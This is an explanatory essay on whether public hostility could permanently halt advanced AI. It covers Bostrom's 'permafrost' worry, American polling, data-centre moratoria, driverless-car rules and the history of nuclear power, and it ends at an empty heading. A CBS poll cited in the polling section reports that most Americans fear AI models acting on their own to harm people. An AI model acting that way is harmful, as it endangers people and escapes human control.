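# Whether public hostility could permanently block advanced AI, and how much concern is appropriate

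## What is the worry that fear of AI could go too far?

Some writers who take the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously also worry that fear of it could go too far. Fear could harden into such hostility that governments or social pressure permanently stop advanced AI, and humanity would lose whatever benefits it might have brought. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, a far stronger form, as "any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field".

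Bostrom also voiced this worry in November 2023, in an interview with the online magazine UnHerd (2023). At the time, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to raise alarm about AI. In the interview he called the upsides of AI enormous and said he had "started slightly worrying" that the new attention to its risks might overshoot. The result could be a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops the technology.

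He told UnHerd that people "like to move in herds", and that negative talk could spread until AI was so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it. That stigma might lead to something close to a permanent ban. Humanity could then go extinct from another cause, "maybe synthetic biology" (the design and construction of new organisms or biological parts), without ever having developed advanced AI.

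He hedged this heavily. He thought a permafrost was "still" unlikely, only less unlikely than a year before, and he gave no probability. He also said that AI was more dangerous than most people had realised, and that the "optimal level of concern" was slightly above the level at the time. He wanted the world to reach that level "and stop there", but he was worried by how fast concern was rising and by the chance that nothing would stop it at the right point.

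### How Bostrom came to the worry

Bostrom expressed one half of this view well before 2023. In an interview with John Thornhill for the *Financial Times* (Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*), he said that "it would be a tragedy if this kind of superintelligence were never developed". He also thought it was too early to regulate AI in general, though he saw a use for rules on self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance.

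In those years, Bostrom did not expect that the tragedy might happen. In a 2014 interview, Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he called the question of whether people should stop building AIs "somewhat idle, since there is no prospect of us actually doing so". His reasons were that many separate lines of work could contribute to machine intelligence, including hardware design, statistics, neuroscience and robotics, and that each offered strong incentives for small advances. The people doing the work were also numerous and lived all over the world.

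In late 2023, just after Britain hosted a global summit on AI and the White House issued an executive order on it, Bostrom told UnHerd that public discussion had changed strikingly over the previous six to twelve months. He credited the change mainly to technical progress, since people could see how much OpenAI's language models had improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4. So the same advances that brought superintelligence closer also made a ban on it thinkable. But the obstacles he had listed in 2014 remained, and anyone who now expects a permanent ban has to explain how hostility would overcome them.

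Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In the last, a brief moratorium meant to give safety work time to catch up "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

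He also thinks some kinds of halt are more likely than others to become permanent. If the leading developer slows down on its own to take extra precautions, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can outlast its purpose, but the risk of permanence is lower when officials act on practical, technical grounds than when a broad political movement against AI has stigmatised "the very idea of superintelligence". The risk is higher still under a tightly enforced international prohibition, because the work could not continue anywhere. This adds a mechanism to the 2023 worry, since stigma affects both whether a halt begins and how hard it is to lift.

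A halt might persist even without much hostility. People discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, so they may postpone the launch each time the planned date arrives. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Repeated delay could also happen if everyone's preferences were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, waiting a few decades always suits them, and by then their successors have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is less sure of that where a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, controls the timing.

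The 2026 paper may not fully express Bostrom's settled opinion. He opened the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that he had set aside the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk, and that this work "might never get done". He told a critic in the comments that he would not argue that the paper's moral standpoint was the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered. This did not reassure the statistician Olle Haggstrom, an admirer of Bostrom's earlier book. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The dispute has little bearing on the paper's passage about permanent bans, because people can agree about what a pause may turn into while disagreeing about whose interests count.

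### A delay, a long pause and a permanent block

People who argue about "stopping AI" often mean different things. A moratorium is an official or voluntary halt to an activity, usually announced as temporary. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked for a six-month moratorium on training the largest AI systems. An indefinite pause has no fixed end date. The campaign group PauseAI wants this kind of pause, as its representative Joep Meindertsma explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. It would cover only the largest models and last until developers can build AI that is provably safe, so it would never end if nobody found such a proof.

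An indefinite pause does not have to last forever, and its advocates may not want it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

In a de facto ban, rules or stigma stop the technology even though no law forbids it. This would happen, for example, if regulators licensed advanced AI only on proof of a safety standard that no developer could meet. A permanent block means that nobody ever develops advanced AI. It is an outcome rather than a policy, and it could result from any of these halts or from a loss of interest.

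The losses differ greatly in size. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure all diseases and ageing.

- A delay of six months. About 170,000 people die every day, by the figure Bostrom uses, which comes to some 31 million in half a year. That is a ceiling on the deaths the delay could cause, since new treatments would take time to reach people and could not prevent every death. Everyone else still gets the benefits, and if the six months make the launch safer, the delay may save more lives than it costs.
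- A pause of a hundred years. Nearly everyone now alive dies before it ends. Their descendants still inherit the technology, perhaps in a much safer form.
- A permanent block. The descendants lose it as well, and so does every generation after them.

How much the last step matters depends on which ethical view one takes. On a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist, a century's pause is almost as bad as a permanent block, because hardly anyone alive today would live to see the pause end. On an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may never be born, a permanent block is far worse. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper on delayed technology that even very long delays can be the best choice on the impersonal view, provided they lower existential risk. On his assumptions, this argument can't justify a permanent block, because the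 benefits that would make the wait worthwhile never come.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The worry about fear of AI concerns the second kind of loss. Bostrom told UnHerd that an existential catastrophe might consist in humanity "getting ourselves permanently locked into some radically suboptimal state", and that it must have "some sort of indefinite longevity". The collapse of present civilisation might not qualify, since another could arise hundreds or thousands of years later. Likewise, a pause on AI that people eventually lift would not be an existential catastrophe, however much harm it did. A permanent block could be one, and Bostrom would probably consider it one, because he believes that "all the paths to really great futures" lead through machine superintelligence. Someone who thinks humanity can flourish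 without superintelligence would see the same outcome as a missed opportunity, or as a danger avoided.

Bostrom imagined the public concluding that the world should wait a thousand years before building advanced AI, and objected that civilisation is unlikely to "remain on track" for that long. If he is right, a pause that everyone sincerely means to end could become permanent, because by then there might be no one left to end it, or no one able to build advanced AI.

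### The argument in five premises

Bostrom was talking to a journalist and did not lay out a proof. Set out in steps, the worry comes to this:

1. Hostility to AI can grow past the level at which it is still useful.
2. Hostility of that strength can stop the development of advanced AI, through law or through a de facto ban.
3. The stop can last, so that advanced AI never arrives.
4. The loss would be vast.
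5. Other dangers continue in the meantime, including some that advanced AI could have reduced.

Too much concern about AI also carries a serious risk, which people should weigh against the risk of too little concern.

Concern is about how likely and how bad people think a harm is, and how much they want done about it, while hostility is opposition to the technology itself. People can be concerned without being hostile, as Bostrom is, since he has worried about AI for decades and wants it built. His argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that rising concern tends to turn into hostility, or at least adds to it.

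The first three premises form a chain, and the probability of a permanent block by this route is a product:

P(block) = P(excess hostility) × P(stop, given excess hostility) × P(the stop is permanent, given that it happens)

Illustrative probabilities of one half, one fifth and one tenth multiply to 1 per cent. The whole can therefore be improbable even when each link looks plausible, which fits Bostrom's "unlikely". The fourth premise is meant to explain why an improbable outcome should trouble anyone. The fifth adds to the harm from any halt, so someone who rejects the third premise entirely can still think a twenty-year pause would be dangerous.

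Each premise needs different evidence. Opinion polls could help test the first if they separate worry about particular harms from opposition to AI itself and repeat the same questions over several years. It would also help to know whether hostility falls or keeps rising when a danger turns out smaller than people feared. An accident may provide a test. Loupia (2026) reports in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* ("What if the world were better off without AI?") that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, expects an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, in the form of a huge failure of the power supply or the banks. Polls alone cannot settle the first premise, because judging whether hostility is "past the useful level" requires some way of determining what that level is.

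Assessing the second premise requires a record of what opposition has actually stopped, in AI and in earlier technologies. The record has to separate projects that public anger ended from those that only moved elsewhere and those that would have failed anyway for lack of money or demand. Many past moratoria have ended, so historians can study who lifted them and why to judge how long a block on AI might last. Enforcing one would depend on how much compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) a dangerous model requires and how easily inspectors could find it. A single capable country that refused to join could break a worldwide block.

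The fourth premise, that permanently blocking advanced AI would be a loss, depends on both empirical and moral questions. These include what advanced AI could achieve that human researchers with weaker AI could not, how likely it is that launching it would kill everyone or nearly everyone, and how much weight people not yet born deserve. Hinton doubts this premise too. Loupia reports that he wonders whether humanity would have done better never to develop AI at all. If so, a permanent block might be no loss, and the argument fails even if the first three premises are true.

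The last premise depends on estimates of background risk, meaning the yearly chance of death or of existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. Bostrom expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive, and in 2023 he said he would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology. A world that halts AI would still face any dangers from misuse of the systems it already has. Applying the premise requires knowing which of these dangers advanced AI would reduce, how soon, and whether the systems built along the way would first make some of them worse.

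## How hostile is the public to AI, and what has that stopped so far?

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought the pace was too fast.

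Other pollsters get similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly" on a similar question in February, while 2 per cent chose "too slowly" and 16 per cent were unsure. YouGov (2026), which polls an online panel that anyone can join, got 71 per cent in early May. These results are consistent, but they are weak evidence of hostility, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want it developed.

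Wording can change poll results a lot, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because panels open to anyone can give very inaccurate results. In one such panel, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent in Pew's random panel.

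| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | nearly 40% see more harm than good | 9% see more good than harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 42% expect a negative effect on the country over ten years | 17% expect a positive effect |
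| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited than concerned |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

The Ipsos row gives only the two ends of a longer scale. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's, which helps explain why Pew's survey shows a much smaller share of optimists than Quinnipiac's.

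Many Americans also fear the worst outcomes. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. We can't tell from the answers how large they think the risk is, since someone could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

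Bostrom's worry in 2023 was partly about how fast public concern about AI was rising. Pew has asked Americans the same basic question since 2021, and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The next three readings were 51, 50 and 52 per cent, so on this measure the surge that alarmed Bostrom was real but levelled off almost as soon as he had described it.

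Other polls show attitudes still worsening. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that concern was still rising quickly in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Pew's question may miss part of this because it counts how many people are more concerned than excited, so a person who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times.

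### Slower, regulated, stopped or built somewhere else

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But they were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and they wanted to slow its development, not stop it.

Support for regulation is broader still, but it is an even poorer sign of hostility. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports from the same survey that even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent agreed.

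Support for a halt depends heavily on the terms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI and organised the 2023 open letter, surveyed Americans about advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The two shares total well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Many people evidently see "slow down" and "pause until it's safe" as much the same request.

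Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and got the result closest to Bostrom's fear. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent believed that people would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined the term as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, which is closer to advanced AI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. A majority therefore objected to the technology itself, not just to one of its uses. But voters who would trust a government project, or who want companies to wait until they can control such a system, would give the same answer as voters who want it never built. None of these polls included a question about whether advanced AI should never exist.

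People can vote to keep a data centre out of their town without opposing AI, even if they use a chatbot every day and hope that AI cures cancer. Data centres house the computers that train and run AI systems, and people who live near a proposed site worry about electricity bills, water, noise and emissions. Many would object to a cement works for similar reasons.

### Opinion abroad, and what people do

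Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Worry was highest in Western countries, according to Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West", meaning that anxiety about where AI will lead tends to be greater in rich countries, even though daily use is common there. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 per cent of Americans called AI's current effect on society negative, 10 per cent called it positive, and most called it mixed. Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin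 America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

A permanent block would have to hold everywhere, so the variation in hostility between countries makes one less likely. Simply counting countries overstates this point, though, because many of the leading AI companies are American, and a hostile majority in the United States could slow the field more than one almost anywhere else.

More than a billion people now use AI, and in the United States use has grown while opinion has worsened. The share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent. At work, the share who never used it fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly one adult in four used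 a chatbot every day by early 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports rising use and worsening views, with seven in ten Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Some of this use is reluctant, since employers increasingly expect it. Even so, banning today's systems would take something away from a large part of the electorate, which politicians usually dislike doing. Systems that haven't been built yet have no users to object to a ban. Someone who likes a chatbot that drafts letters can still oppose a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, and would lose nothing they already have if it were never built.

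### The pauses on data centres

Opponents have had their most visible successes against data centres, which need land, power and permits that a council or a governor can withhold. Congress has passed no law restricting the development of advanced AI, and a town council has no say over what an AI company trains.

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide data center moratorium, to last one year. It pauses environmental permits for projects that would draw 50 megawatts or more, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by the cooling equipment maker Iceotope. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) reported that by early September Texas was the only other state with a full block on permits. Legislators in at least fifteen states had introduced moratorium bills, but Heatmap expected few if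 any to pass soon.

Some of the states most eager to stop data centres have few built or planned. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, wants a statewide pause, though the state has almost no data centres. Maine's legislature passed a ban in the spring, but the governor vetoed it in April. Developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity in Maine, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

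Texas is a far larger market, and its freeze is harder to read as hostility, because an official with no objection to AI could still want to sort through the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid before approving more. The state began an audit of those projects on 3 August, and its environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centres on 21 September. In April the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, mostly from data centres, in a state whose record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge 311 gigawatts of the data-centre demand in that queue to be "phantom", meaning that they doubt anyone will build it.

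Cities and counties have gone further than the states, adopting more than 300 moratoria by October. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most were pauses while officials wrote development standards, and few were outright bans. Seattle's council voted unanimously in June to freeze large new data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails. Minneapolis paused the largest ones for six months. The vote was closer in Memphis, where an eighteen-month pause failed when the council split 6–6, and a 135-day pause then passed by 7 votes to 5.

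Many governments have restricted data centres before any developer applied to build one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several, including Independence County in Arkansas, where officials citing water supply adopted a moratorium through 2031 though nobody had proposed a specific project. A county in Kentucky has banned data centres permanently. Boise, in Idaho, adopted its moratorium on 10 November with no applications pending. Edmond, in Oklahoma, extended an existing pause to the end of June 2027. Bostrom fears repeated extensions of this kind on a larger scale. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that such pauses work only if officials use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

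Voters have been even more one-sided than councils. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states in 2026. By 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 of them, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Some of those votes imposed new restrictions, while others rejected proposals that would have encouraged building.

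Opponents' record of 46 out of 47 overstates how well they would do across the whole country. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and several dealt with zoning, noise or tax breaks rather than whether to allow data centres at all. Data Center Watch also sees little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections. Still, the results show that local opposition can win almost wherever it gets a direct vote.

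### Why the counts of damage conflict

Estimates of what all this has stopped differ enormously. Press reports credit Data Center Watch with a count of about 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in a single quarter. Headlines in September 2026, when it released its report on the second quarter, put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion. The research firm behind SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, by contrast, checked projects one by one and found that the moratoria were likely to delay just three. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives the October figures. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoria, and about 2.3 gigawatts of it faced delay, against 38 gigawatts that the firm expected to come online in 2027. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

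The gap between 21 and 2.3 comes from asking what each pause does to each project. A moratorium delays a data centre only if three things are true:

- the site lies inside the area and the rule covers a project of that kind;
- the developer still needs the approval that officials have suspended;
- the developer needs it before the pause expires.

Most of the exposed capacity fails at least one of these tests. A six-month pause doesn't stop a project that already has its building permit, or one that won't need the permit until after the pause ends.

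The two firms also start from different lists of projects. A company can announce a vast campus without financing, a grid connection or a customer. If the local council then refuses to rezone the land, a tally based on announcements can include billions of dollars in blocked investment. Knuhtsen and colleagues leave such proposals out of their near-term forecast, so a refusal doesn't affect it. They also dispute the widely repeated claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. That claim came from an estimate that only about 5 of 12 expected gigawatts were under construction, but they calculate that the two largest operators alone were building more than that.

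Both counts could be accurate, because opponents may have defeated dozens of real proposals without much reducing the computing power that AI companies will have next year. That computing power matters more to whether hostility could permanently block advanced AI. Neither count includes projects that developers never propose because they expect opposition.

Both firms have incentives that could bias their estimates. Data Center Watch sells reports on the political risks facing data-centre projects, which look more necessary when the count of disrupted projects is high. SemiAnalysis sells site-level data to the largest data-centre operators, chip suppliers and investors, many of whom profit if building continues. It has also publicly forecast very rapid growth and has a reason to defend that forecast. However, its customers would lose money if it missed real delays, and its method is better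 suited to measuring lost capacity because it traces each restriction to a particular site and permit.

One case studied by Knuhtsen and colleagues shows how hard it is to blame a delay on hostility alone. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a large campus in New Mexico, and Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. The developers had designed two gas-fired power systems with emissions just under a pollution threshold, and state officials doubted that emissions would stay below it. When Oracle switched to fuel cells, it still needed a new gas pipeline, and the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal staff also objected that a historic-preservation approval was missing. Organised opponents slowed each stage, and the state cited about 7,155 public comments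 when it postponed its review. The pipeline problem would have been serious even without the opponents, but it also gave them more opportunity to delay the project. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely kills a well-financed project but can delay it enough to miss a deadline.

### How much could slip after 2027

The October audit excluded the Texas freeze, and the outlook has worsened since. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, wrote on 1 November that the projects planned for 2027 were largely secure, because about three-quarters of the capacity due in the top twenty states was already under construction. They were less sure of 2028. Construction had not started on most of the 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity they forecast for that year, and Texas accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the total.

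The length of Texas's freeze therefore matters more than hundreds of local pauses. The grid operator plans to file its audit on 10 December. Officials could then reopen permitting, but the filing doesn't require them to. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that a freeze would last almost a year if it continued until new state rules took effect. Oregon has also suspended air and water permits until July 2027.

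Barkin and colleagues then looked at the candidates for governor in the states with the most capacity planned for 2028. Nine of the twenty nominees wanted a pause on new construction and eleven wanted conditions, with about an even split by party. If every state with a candidate proposing a pause elected that candidate, the pauses could affect roughly 30 gigawatts of that capacity. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would fall to 5.7 gigawatts. Both figures are upper limits on the capacity delayed, because some projects would already have their permits.

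A developer can meet permit conditions by paying for a grid upgrade, changing the cooling design or subsidising local electricity bills, but it can't build during a pause, when the agency has stopped issuing permits. Hostility that produces conditions makes AI more expensive, and perhaps better for people living near data centres, but doesn't stop it.

Investors took the elections seriously. On 5 November the main index of American-listed chip companies fell 12.2 per cent, its worst day since March 2020 (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*). Meta's president said that Democratic victories would make new data centres harder to build, and the bank UBS estimated that about 30 per cent of American capacity additions for 2028 were at risk of a pause. That would be about 19 of the 62.2 gigawatts forecast. The fall in share prices may have had other causes,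 and capacity "at risk" may still arrive on time, but 19 gigawatts is far more than the 2.3 gigawatts of October.

Some of the lost capacity would go elsewhere. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, about as much as the industry had built in its entire history up to 2024. Other countries are not always welcoming either. In Queensland, Australia, the state government told a local council to hold its decision on a 1.44-gigawatt campus for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while the state finished its rules for data centres. The pause was 60 business days, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). One objector was a unit of the oil and gas company Shell, whose objection is not evidence of public fear of superintelligence.

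Opposition has so far raised costs and delayed a modest amount of computing capacity, and larger delays are a real possibility in 2028. It has not yet stopped companies from training more capable models. A shortage of computing power could slow that work, but a company can respond by shifting computers from serving customers to research, or by using its existing computers more efficiently.

### Driverless cars

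It is hard to measure what the public loses when a data centre project fails. The loss is easier to measure with driverless cars, because a company can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, Fortune reported that November.

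By Waymo's own figure, a restriction that sends passengers back to human-driven cars on the same roads causes injuries that driverless cars would have avoided. Waymo has an obvious interest in that figure, and it wouldn't apply to other companies' cars or to passengers who would otherwise have taken a train.

People can seek restrictions on AI for different reasons, without being hostile to AI as such. In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, tried to protect jobs by backing a California bill to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Drivers still fear for their jobs, and Ron Theusch, a Minnesota trucker quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. In San Francisco,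 city officials complained that driverless taxis got in the way of fire crews. In August 2023 they opposed letting the companies carry paying passengers around the clock, but state regulators allowed it.

Regulators have imposed some of the strictest restrictions after incidents. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

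The freeway ban fits Bostrom's description of a halt for practical, technical reasons, which he thinks is less likely to become permanent. The ban covers the kind of road where the cars failed, and Waymo can try to correct the fault. As of 18 November, the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The ban can be reasonable despite the cars' good safety record, because an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how a car will handle a rare situation, such as a closed lane full of workers. Hostility would become a more plausible explanation if officials kept the ban after Waymo had shown that the problem was fixed.

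Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the business in December 2024, after Cruise had lost customers, time and trust because of the suspension. The incident helped end Cruise, but Waymo kept expanding its own driverless service.

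## Has public opposition held back useful technologies before?

Organised opposition to AI is too recent for anyone to know how long it could hold the technology back. Nuclear power has faced organised opponents for half a century, and genetically modified (GM) crops for about thirty years. Opponents of both won laws, court rulings and long delays, and economists have tried to estimate what the delays cost.

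### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood the problem, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most researchers who later looked for illness nearby found no clear effect. Many people date the decline of American nuclear power to the accident.

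The decline in American reactor orders had started before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and they ordered none between 1978 and 2008. But a reactor took ten years or more to build, so the number in operation kept rising, from about 70 at the time of the accident to 112 in 1990. Counting plants as they opened therefore suggests a boom that lasted through the 1980s, even though orders had stopped before the accident.

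Opponents contributed to nuclear power's early slump. In 1971 people living near the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that made federal regulators weigh the environmental effects of each reactor, and licensing nearly stopped for about eighteen months. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. The United States has no permanent repository for that waste, so the condition remains unmet fifty years later. Only federal regulators may judge whether a reactor is safe, but the Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983 because the state had defended it on economic grounds.

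After the accident, opponents gained a new way to stop a plant. Federal regulators began to require an evacuation plan for the ten miles around each reactor, which normally needs the help of local police and officials. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in one for the Shoreham plant, saying nobody could evacuate that part of Long Island in time. The owner finished the plant anyway, at a cost of about $6 billion. It ran only for low-power tests, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close it before it had sold any electricity commercially.

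Few cases were as clear as Shoreham. More often, opposition raised costs by delaying projects, because a utility pays interest on its loans from the day it starts building. A company that owes $1 billion at 12 per cent, a plausible rate for the early 1980s, owes about $400 million more after waiting three years for a permit. It may then cancel the project and truthfully give cost as the reason.

### Did fear or money stop the reactors?

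The main rival explanation is that cost overruns and cheap gas, not protesters, stopped American nuclear power. The headline of a 2016 Scientific American article, *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, sums up a milder version, in which the 1986 accident was one factor among several.

Cheap gas can't explain the slump in reactor orders. Gas was scarce in the United States in the 1970s, and federal law restricted its use in new power stations from 1978 to 1987. It became very cheap only with the spread of fracking after about 2008, which badly hurt the finances of nuclear plants that were already running. AP's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that three plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa closed before their licences expired, largely because their owners could not sell the electricity cheaply enough. The Pennsylvania plant,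 Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1, was kept shut by regulators and lawsuits for six years after the accident in the neighbouring reactor. It reopened in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money.

Slower growth in demand explains more of the early slump. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973, a rate that doubles demand every decade, and utilities had ordered plants to match. Growth then fell by more than half. Utilities cancelled coal plants too, which fear of radiation can't explain. IIIEE's *Why nuclear power not used more countries* describes a similar pattern worldwide, based on a study of when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, every rich or large country with fast-growing demand connected one, except a few with huge reserves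 of fossil fuel, such as Australia and Saudi Arabia. By the 1990s hardly any such markets remained. This is evidence about why few new countries adopted nuclear power, but it doesn't explain why countries that already had reactors stopped building more.

The cost overruns are harder to classify, because opposition may have caused some of them. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tests this by comparing nuclear plants with coal plants in the same American states. If inflation, high interest rates or expensive labour had caused the overruns, coal plants should have gone over budget too. But states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs only for nuclear plants, at a time when several leading environmentalists preferred coal to nuclear power. The study rightly treats the result as suggestive, since those states may also have imposed safety rules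 that were worth the money.

Reactors can also go far over budget even when few people oppose them. Georgia Power and its partners opened two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, with support from the state and a federal loan guarantee. The project cost roughly $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. The earlier halt in construction may have contributed to the overrun, as defenders of nuclear power argue, because builders had to relearn how to build reactors after thirty years without orders. But that can't explain the overruns of the early 1970s, when the industry had plenty of practice.

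Public opposition probably made American reactors more expensive and stopped a few outright, but weak demand would have ended much of the boom anyway. Any estimate of the harm from opposition has to separate it from the effect of weak demand.

### Counting the reactors that nobody built

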